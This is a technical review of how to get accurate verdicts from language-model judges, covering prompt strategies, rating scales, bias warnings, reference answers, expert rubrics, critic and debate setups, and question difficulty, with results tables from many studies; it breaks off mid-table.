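### Criteria, examples and reasoning

Jayarao and colleagues measured how several additions to a plain prompt affect the accuracy of small judges. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The pairs cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. They gave each judge every pair in both orders. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups.

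| Addition to the plain prompt | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Computing cost for Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% | 1× |
| Repeated votes | 53.8% | 68.1% | 80.0% | 3× |
| Seven worked examples | 56.4% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Written rubric | 52.9% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reasoning mode | 62.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning mode, a model setting rather than a phrase in the prompt, makes a Qwen3 model write out its working at length before it replies. It added about ten points for all three judges and took far less computation than seven worked examples, which the judge has to process again on every call. Software that stores the processed examples can reduce this computation. The first three examples gave most of the benefit, raising the 4B model's average to 82.2%, and four more added only 1.4 points.

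The exception was safety, where a rubric raised the 4B model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning mode raised it only to 87.7%. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalised refusing a harmless request. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety grading depends on a policy. A judge can't work out the evaluator's policy by reasoning, the way it can work out a sum.

A judge can also write its own rubric. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, suspect that judges are inconsistent because they apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. They gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. *Local inconsistency* is the flip rate over all the pairs. *Global inconsistency* is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking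 of the six answers. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is globally inconsistent even if its verdict on each pair is the same in both orders.

Prompting judges to write their own rubric cut local inconsistency by 16.1% and global inconsistency by 11.0%. Deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement. Neither measure uses correct answers, so these figures don't show that the verdicts became more accurate. Feng and colleagues found that the more consistent of their 13 judges were also more accurate on two labelled tests, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89, but this compares different models. A weak judge that doesn't know what a good answer needs could write a poor rubric and apply it consistently.

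Asking a judge for a short explanation is a weaker intervention than using reasoning mode. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Judges and annotators chose the better answer, or a tie, on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the three possible choices (first answer, second answer or tie).

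When judges assessed all five criteria in one call, asking them for explanations raised their average score by 1.4 points. The three weakest judges gained 7.0 points, while six of the other nine did worse. The share of usable verdicts in the weakest judges' replies also rose by 10.9 percentage points, so much of their gain may come from better-formed replies.

Giving each criterion its own call didn't help either. Without explanations, it made almost no difference on average. With explanations, it lowered every judge's score, by 3.0 points on average. One call for all the criteria is cheaper and, on this evidence, at least as good.

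A coherent explanation is also poor evidence that the verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues showed annotators the explanations for wrong verdicts, without the questions or answers. The annotators could tell which wrong verdict the explanation supported in 87% of cases, and the explanation pointed to the right verdict in only 2%.

### Scale and output format

Small changes of wording alter many verdicts, and the damage depends on the scale. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions meant to ask for the same thing. One instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct", for example, and another whether it was "accurate". The researchers also repeated each instruction unchanged as a baseline. The cost of rewording is then

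loss = agreement when the wording stays the same − agreement when it changes

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when it changed. These figures are averages over the judges that were consistent enough to measure.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
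| Rate how coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Say whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from using a five-point scale. The loss fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3). Two clearly defined verdicts are therefore a safer default for a weaker judge than a score out of five or ten. Some of the added stability is only apparent, though, because two verdicts hide small shifts, such as from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one. The stability measure also doesn't show whether the verdicts are accurate.

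If the prompt allows ties, it should specify when to use them. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators called 95% of the safety comparisons a tie, which is usually sensible when both answers are harmless. Judges chose ties far less often. On the Yoruba safety comparisons, GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models almost always picked a winner and agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time.

The program that reads the verdicts also needs to accept replies that don't quite follow the requested format. Only 76.9% of the judges' replies followed it exactly, but a more flexible program recovered 90.5% of the verdicts.

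### Warnings against known biases

A prompt can name a bias and tell the judge to resist it. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared such warnings with self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, looks for signs of bias in it and then decides again. The table shows how often three judges chose the correct answer in two tests, one where the wrong answer contained invented citations and one for bias towards longer answers.

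| Test | Judge | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Invented citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Invented citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

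Warnings worked best against invented citations. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of these cases wrong. A warning corrected 62 of them, and self-critique corrected only 28. The critique typically identified the citation as false but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Self-critique did better than the warning against length bias, where the warning slightly lowered the accuracy of two judges.

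The citation results probably overstate how much a warning helps in practice. In every pair, only the wrong answer had citations, so a judge could have scored 100% by always choosing the answer without them. In ordinary use, the answer with sources is often the better one. A test of a warning should therefore include pairs in which the better answer has the feature the judge is warned about.

Self-critique needs extra calls and works best when the prompt names the bias. Yin and colleagues report that, for Claude Opus 4.6, a general request to look for "any systematic bias" was nearly as effective as naming the bias. That holds for several biases but not for length, where the general request raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, while naming the bias raised it to 98.6%.

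### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compares a plain prompt with eight other strategies, including scoring five criteria, reasoning step by step, judging both orders, repeated votes and mixed panels. When the two orders led to different verdicts, Soumik recorded a tie. The *combined* strategy puts the criteria and step-by-step reasoning into one prompt and runs it in both orders. The table shows how often five judges agreed with people on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

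| Judge | Plain | Criteria | Step by step | Both orders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |

With the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison and Claude Sonnet 4 about $0.015. Soumik concludes that a mid-tier model with the right strategy can outperform leading models at a much lower cost.

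"Match" would be a safer word than "outperform". The gap between 71.0% and 69.5% is six pairs out of 400, and the margins of error largely overlap (67% to 76% for Flash, 65% to 74% for Claude). Flash's 71.0% is also the highest of the 25 results in the table, and the highest of many results is usually partly due to luck.

The improvement within each judge is better evidence, because it compares two strategies on the same pairs. The combined strategy corrected 47 of Flash's verdicts and spoiled 17. McNemar's test, a standard test for such comparisons, uses only these changes:

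(|corrected − spoiled| − 1)² / (corrected + spoiled)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Flash's result is 29² / 64 = 13.1, and Claude's is 22.0, from 69 verdicts corrected and 23 spoiled. But a new prompt can change many verdicts with little net gain. For GPT-4o, the combined strategy corrected 42 verdicts and spoiled 39, a result of 0.05.

Better wording explains only part of Flash's gain. Judging each pair in both orders added 4.7 points on its own, while the criteria and the step-by-step reasoning added 2.0 each. People called 24% of the pairs a tie, but Flash called only 4% a tie with the plain prompt, 13% when it judged both orders, and 16% with the combined strategy. Some unstable verdicts therefore became ties, in a test where a tie was often the correct answer.

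Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. Judging both orders lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, and the combined strategy cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 74.0% to 87.0%, above Flash's best result of 83.0%. So the cheaper judge's small lead on MT-Bench doesn't hold on harder pairs when each judge uses its best strategy.

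A strategy can also reduce one bias and increase another. Reasoning step by step lowered Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but it moved GPT-4o's preference for longer answers from −0.04 to +0.26.

MT-Bench's answers come from 2023 models, which are probably weaker than all five judges, so the comparison doesn't settle the hardest case, where the judge is weaker than the model it grades. A prompt that helps a judge agree with people about those answers may do little to help it find a stronger model's mistakes.

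### Are weaker judges harder to instruct?

There is some evidence that weaker judges struggle with long prompts. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* reported that judges were sensitive to the length and complexity of the prompt, even when they only had to mark trivia answers "correct" or "incorrect". Those judges are now old, but very small models still struggle with long instructions. The safety rubric that added 11 points for Qwen3-4B and 13 for Qwen3-1.7B lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%. Jayarao and colleagues describe the rubric as better across model sizes, but their figures for the smallest model contradict this.

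Weak judges also have more trouble replying in the requested format. In *PRIMEAPE*, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini gave a usable verdict 63% to 74% of the time, while most of the larger judges did so more than 95% of the time.

Above this basic level, a judge's size is a poor guide to how much rewording the prompt will affect it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording lowered agreement on coherence by 33 points for Llama 3 8B and only 6 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, as one might expect. But within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 3.6 points on choosing passages and the 14-billion-parameter model only 0.4. The researchers have also withdrawn an earlier version of the study, along with its claim that the newest models are the least consistent. They tested few of the largest models and none from OpenAI, so the very best judges may still differ from small ones.

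Wording can also change which judge looks best. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The three weakest judges stayed near the bottom, and most of the reordering was among the better ones. Judges with similar scores can change places after small shifts, so this doesn't mean that good judges are more sensitive to wording.

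The clearest reason not to borrow a prompt from another judge is that the same prompting strategy can raise one judge's scores and lower another's. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine strategies with four open judges in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the choice of strategy explained only 1.2%, and the interaction between them, meaning how a strategy's effect differed from judge to judge, explained another 5.6%.

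When the instructions were translated into the language of the graded text, for example, Gemma 3 27B's ratings rose by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, while Aya Expanse 32B's fell by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's fell by 2.16 points. Most of the graded texts were human-written references, so a change in score doesn't by itself show which judge became more accurate. But Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of machine translations in African languages, and found the same pattern. With translated instructions, Gemma's correlation with the human ratings was its highest, 0.455, and Aya's was its lowest, 0.219. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so poor translations may explain part of the effect.

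Telling the judge to act as an expert in the task and language gave the best average correlation with human ratings, 0.483 over three sets of texts. It is reasonable to try this strategy first, although it wasn't the best one for Gemma on the African translations. Changing the strategy affected related judges more similarly. The average scores that two Qwen2.5 judges gave under the different strategies had a correlation of 0.82, while Gemma's had almost no correlation with any other judge's. A prompt that works for one model is therefore a better starting point for a model from the same family than for an unrelated one, but it still needs to be tested on the new model.

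### Choosing a prompt by testing it

The most reliable way to choose a prompt is to try several on labelled examples with the judge that will do the grading. The examples should include wrong answers from the strong models being graded, because the judge is most likely to miss those mistakes. Evaluators should measure TPR and TNR separately, because a stricter prompt can raise TNR by rejecting more answers, right and wrong alike.

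The software and settings should also be the ones that the evaluators will use later. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent program that sent it items in batches of 50. On coherence, its agreement with itself on identical prompts was 99.8% in the direct runs and 68.4% through the agent program.

Measuring a prompt's accuracy on the same examples used to choose it tends to overestimate that accuracy. Suppose a team tries nine prompts on 100 examples, and all nine have a true accuracy of 75%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the nine would score about 81% on average. Prompts tested on the same examples tend to share errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study,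 which used the same comparisons to choose each language's prompt and to evaluate the judges.

The team should divide the labelled examples before trying any prompts, choose a prompt using one part, and then test it once on the other. Different versions of the same question should stay in the same part, so that a prompt can't do well just because it suits the questions used to choose it. If the team rewrites the prompt after a disappointing result, the next final test needs new examples.

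## Reference answers, grading notes and critiques: giving the judge what it lacks

A judge that can't solve a question may lack the knowledge to check an answer to it, even when prompted to check carefully. Evaluators can supply that knowledge as a reference answer, grading notes (short instructions on what a good answer must contain) or a critique by another model.

### From solving to comparing

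Without a reference answer, a judge often solves the question itself and then compares results. With one, it only has to compare. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for maths questions, for example, puts a reference solution before the answer to be graded and includes an instruction to begin by comparing the two.

Suppose that a share *r* of the references is correct, and that the judge compares two answers correctly with probability *m*. If a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong reference, then

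TPR = r × m + (1 − r) × (1 − m)

TNR = m

Neither formula includes the judge's solve rate. With perfect references and an *m* of 95%, TPR and TNR are both 95%, even on questions the judge could never solve. If one reference in five is wrong, TPR falls to 77% because a wrong reference makes correct answers look wrong, while TNR stays at 95%. TNR also falls if the graded model makes the same mistakes as the reference, which is more likely when a related model wrote the reference.

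Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some skill. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models given the reference could accurately judge answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly. But when the question was what Neil Armstrong said on the moon, the judges rejected "one small step for man" because the reference had "a man", while people accepted it.

Finer grading distinctions need a stronger judge. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), two judges were given the correct answer and labelled 330 responses correct, incomplete or incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B matched the human label 179 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 227 times. When correct and incomplete counted as the same label, they were almost level, at 280 and 277 matches.

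### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much a reference answer helps a judge grade questions it would itself answer wrongly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each; one asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers from six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o. Three annotators marked each answer, counting it as wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

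Five of the six models then served as judges. The table shows their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when they marked single answers, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, expert reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
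| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges' verdicts on questions they couldn't answer were little better than chance. The expert reference greatly improved every judge's verdicts. Some of the kappas in the last column are higher than those for solved questions, but this doesn't mean that the judges did better on questions they had failed, because the two groups contain different questions and kappa depends on how many of the answers are wrong.

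The reference mattered more than the choice of judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references could judge the same responses better than GPT-4o without them. References should help a weaker judge most on questions that the graded model can solve but the judge cannot, which are also where an unaided judge is most likely to reject a correct answer.

When a judge writes its own reference, the effect can depend on whether it can solve the question. GPT-4o's kappa when choosing between two answers rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had solved, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it hadn't. Self-written references also made judges more likely to favour their own answers, whereas human references reduced that bias.

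### Wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues also edited the expert solutions to reach a wrong result in the same style. As a further control, they gave the judge a solution to an unrelated question. These are the average kappas on questions GPT-4o had solved.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Expert solution | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o solution that people had checked | 0.61 |
| Solution to another question | 0.50 |
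| None | 0.46 |
| Expert solution edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference was much worse than none. On questions the judge could answer, kappa fell from 0.56 without a reference to 0.22 with a wrong one. On questions it couldn't answer, kappa barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.24. As the formulas predict, the judge's main error was rejecting correct answers.

Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference solutions that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions. They recommend that people check every reference. Checking a model's solution should usually take less time than writing one, and the checked GPT-4o solutions came close to the experts' own, with overlapping margins of error.

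The judges sometimes noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it, which is useful, but a judge may also overrule a correct reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on factual questions by replacing the true reference with another name or term. The judges were told to grade by the reference, so they should have accepted an answer that matched the replacement and rejected the true answer.

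Many judges didn't grade according to the replacement reference answer. On a set of science questions, with replacements of the same type as the true answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but that of its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5's from 97.6% to 95.3%. The most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the replacement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, taking repeated votes and giving more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

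A judge that rejects a false reference is arguably behaving sensibly, so these failures are less alarming than they look from the numbers. They matter most when the evaluator knows something newer than the judge's training data. Another of Lee and colleagues' tests is more relevant to a weak judge on hard questions. Using only questions the judge had answered wrongly, they compared grading against the true reference with grading against the judge's own wrong answer, and accuracy was nearly the same. They conclude that judges grade well when the reference agrees with what they believe. But the true reference contradicted the judge's own answer every time, and the judge followed it about as well, perhaps because it was less sure of answers it got wrong.

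### Solutions, guidelines and image descriptions

Evaluators can give a judge more than the correct answer. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, use the term *privileged information* for anything the judge sees and the graded model doesn't. It can be a worked solution, a description of an image, earlier human ratings or a set of guidelines. For example, one guideline for a cooking question is to check that the response mentions adding a splash of cold water before cooking the eggs. The researchers put this material under its own heading in the judge's prompt, with no further training.

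They first tested guidelines on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs of answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4%. The cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 82.1% to 88.0%, almost the same as Pro's score without guidelines. The largest gains were on hard chat questions, where Flash rose from 63.5% to 77.2%.

Each set of guidelines covered every question in a group, rather than a single question. For ordinary chat and safety questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the guidelines from 20 rated responses in each group, so they gave the judge some information about the preferences of the people who had labelled the test. This is legitimate when those preferences are the standard, but the gains may be smaller on a new set of questions.

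Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, can be used to compare different kinds of information given to a judge. The judge chose between answers by Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, seeing each pair eight times in alternating order. The table shows the rank correlation between its ratings and the average of about five human ratings.

| Information given to the judge | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
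|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Guidelines | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Image description | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reference answer | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Reference answer and guidelines | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.64 |

With a reference and guidelines, both judges did better than an individual human rater, who reached 0.55. The human raters also had the reference answers, though, which makes agreement easier. Guidelines alone added almost nothing for Flash and only 0.04 for Pro, so the table doesn't support the claim by Zhou, Arnold and colleagues that general guidelines substantially improved grading even without a reference. Guidelines helped much more alongside a reference, perhaps because they put correctness ahead of length.

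The researchers also estimated how many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes a simple bias could explain. With the added information, the share of errors that favoured the longer answer fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share that favoured markdown fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. The share that favoured Gemini's own answer rose slightly, from 43.3% to 45.5%, and the researchers conclude that self-preference is harder to remove. But the total number of errors also fell. The percentages are consistent with 30 errors without the information and 11 with it, which would mean that errors favouring Gemini's own answer fell from 13 to five.

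The hardest test used 148 olympiad-level maths problems from MathOdyssey, of which GPT-4 Turbo solved only about 10%. Experts compared 136 pairs of answers, and the judges received the full solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71, the highest of the five judges, although one answer in every pair came from a Claude Sonnet model. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, gained 0.36. A simple program that only checked the final answer reached 0.60, so much of the judges' success came from knowing the result. All five judges did better than the program, probably because they could credit partly correct solutions.

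### Using solutions to make hard questions easier

If every model fails a question, even a perfect judge can't use it to tell them apart. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each worked solution into three hints for the models being tested. Each hint went further than the one before, but none gave the final answer. For a problem that asked for the factors of −16x⁴ + x² + 2x + 1, the first hint suggested looking for a clever way to rewrite the expression, the second pointed to the difference of two squares, and the third rewrote the expression as (x + 1)² − (4x²)².

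The researchers tested the hints on maths problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro each solved less than 10% of the time. With three hints, accuracy rose from nearly zero to over 80%. The difference between Flash and Pro was small without hints, grew with one or two, and shrank again with three. One or two hints also separated models best on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hints written by models other than Claude had much the same effect.

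Hints can change the ranking of models as well as make it clearer. GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro on the original maths problems, but with three hints even Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o by over 30 points. GPT-4o did well at first partly because the researchers had picked problems that the two Gemini models failed. The change in ranking also suggests that a model's ability to follow a partial solution differs from its ability to find one. A ranking based on hints may therefore be a poor guide to which model solves hard problems unaided.

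### When a correct reference misleads

A correct reference can hurt grading on the many tasks that have more than one good answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares giving the judge a reference with giving it the source material, meaning the article or background facts that an answer must agree with. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy at detecting false sentences in news summaries and wrong answers to questions with a single correct answer.

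| What the judge saw besides the answer | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Both | 61.8% | 90.3% |

A news article supports many summaries, so a true sentence may be missing from the reference summary, and the judge may then treat it as unsupported. With the article alone, the judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences as errors. When it also had the reference summary, it flagged 70%, as if it had largely stopped using the article. The reference was much more useful for single-answer questions, partly because a correct answer repeats it. Each half of the table comes from one judge and one dataset, but two repeat runs reproduced the main results.

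References can still help with open-ended requests when the judge only has to choose the better of two answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open judges averaged 72.3% with a basic prompt and 74.0% with an existing prompt that included a reference. A new prompt, RefMatch, raised this to 77.7%, so instructions on how to use the reference also matter. In language teaching, where many replies are acceptable, *L2-Bench* found that a prompt with a reference did about as well as a plain one or slightly better, but adding step-by-step reasoning to it made it worse than the plain prompt.

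When an answer is based on a document, it helps the judge most to see that document. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had found didn't include the cost, though one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply looks careful, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. The judge spotted the error once it could read the passages.

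A more expensive judge didn't make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text, it found almost as many errors as with the full document but raised slightly more false alarms. Requiring it to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms.

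### Expert rubrics

A rubric lists the qualities to grade without specifying one acceptable answer, so it suits open-ended work. It works well when the judge lacks a policy that someone can write down, as with the safety rubric for the small Qwen3 judges, but less well when people apply the criteria using unwritten standards.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested several judges, all given the same criteria, on 5,003 judgments that people had already made. The judges included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. On two yes-or-no checklists, one for chemistry answers and one for health advice, the three language models matched the human label 70% to 80% of the time.

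On all seven of the other datasets, which used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, their average agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 with each other and from 0.18 to 0.53 with the human labels. The language models also repeated 96% of the errors that Jev was most confident about, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a rubric has made their grades correct.

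Some of this gap comes from disagreement among people. On four of the six datasets with several raters, individual raters agreed with their colleagues no better than the judges agreed with the human label. The judges failed most clearly on essays by language learners. A human rater matched the consensus grade exactly 51.4% of the time, while the three language models did so 14% to 30% of the time, mostly because they graded too low. People placed 36.3% of the grades in the top two levels, and none of the three models placed more than 4.2% there.

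Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' rubric, which was the researchers' own version of the criteria. The raters had each dataset's original instructions. But another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, reached 51.0% on the essays with the same text, so missing conventions can't be the whole explanation. Rounding also made the judges look harsher, because nearly half of the essay grades fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

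The researchers propose giving judges a sample essay for each level, but they haven't tested this or measured how the judges would do without a rubric. More expensive models from the same developers repeated most of the same errors, so upgrading the judge probably won't remove the need to check its grades against human ones.

### Critiques by another model

Writing a reference answer or rubric requires knowing what a good answer looks like. When nobody knows, another model can look for mistakes and report them to the judge. A useful critique gives the judge a single claim to check, so it doesn't have to search the whole answer. For example, if the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge only has to check the program on that input.

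A critic also needs to see the user's full instructions. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen those instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, while telling the models to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. Feedback lowered the share nearly as much when the judge saw the general request but not the specific constraints.

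In *debate*, two models argue before a judge. Early experiments had some success when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, because their arguments revealed evidence from it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on maths, coding and logic questions where the judges could see everything the debaters could, and found small gains or none. These results left it unclear whether debate helped a judge check an answer or only passed on hidden facts.

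Elasky and colleagues returned to this question with newer models. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model in a separate role as critic accepted or rejected it and gave reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the full question and answer. They compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

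The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct, with the figure for consultancy first and debate second.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solve rates | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
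| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many correct answers as before. Accepting wrong answers is the error weak judges make most often with strong models. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B and 35B shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and the researchers consider the lower figure the safer estimate.

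Pairings succeeded when the critic was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges and the judges tended to summarise the critiques instead of testing them. The pairing of Qwen3.5-122B and 35B shows that a large gap in solve rates wasn't necessary.

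The gains are measured against consultancy, which makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, so they may differ from the gains over ordinary grading, where the judge sees only the answer. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so the gain over ordinary grading is roughly the critic's lead over the unaided judge.

An evaluator with a strong, trustworthy critic has little reason to add a weaker judge, because the critic's own verdict would be about as accurate. A separate judge makes more sense when the critic might be biased, for example because it is a copy of the graded model. A judge that tests each objection can reject false ones, but it can't make up for errors the critic misses, and the critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing faults.

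Longer debates weren't worthwhile. In the successful pairings, verdicts after the critic's first statement matched those after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time and were equally accurate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant that defended its own answer didn't help as much as adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend one answer, one independent critique and one verdict.

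The two conditions are still a well-supported guess, since the researchers tested only five pairings and couldn't fully separate the conditions from general ability. They also tested only tasks where a program can check the result, so it is unknown whether critiques help with essays or research plans. Before relying on a critic, an evaluator can compare its verdicts with the judge's on a labelled sample, then read some of the judge's explanations to see whether the judge tested the critic's claims.

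## Choosing the questions: difficulty, variety and number

Evaluators want questions that a weak judge can grade accurately and that separate good models, but these aims conflict. A weak judge grades answers to easy questions well, but good models answer nearly all of these questions correctly and get almost the same score. Hard questions separate good models better, but a weak judge rejects many of the correct answers to them.

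### From the true score to the observed score

Let *b* be a model's true score, the share of its answers that are correct. The judge accepts a share TPR of these correct answers. The remaining answers, a share 1 − b, are wrong, and the judge accepts a share 1 − TNR of them. So

observed score = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR)

If the judge has the same TPR and TNR for a second model, subtracting one observed score from the other gives

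observed gap = true gap × (TPR + TNR − 1)

Collot and colleagues showed that the factor in brackets is Youden's J. As questions get harder, the true gap between good models tends to widen while J falls, so the observed gap tends to be largest at intermediate difficulty.

The table gives an invented example in which TNR is 65% at every level of difficulty.

| Questions | True scores | TPR | J | Observed scores | Observed gap | Questions needed | Questions needed with a perfect judge |
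|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% and 97% | 95% | 0.60 | 92.0% and 93.2% | 1.2 points | 3,650 | 735 |
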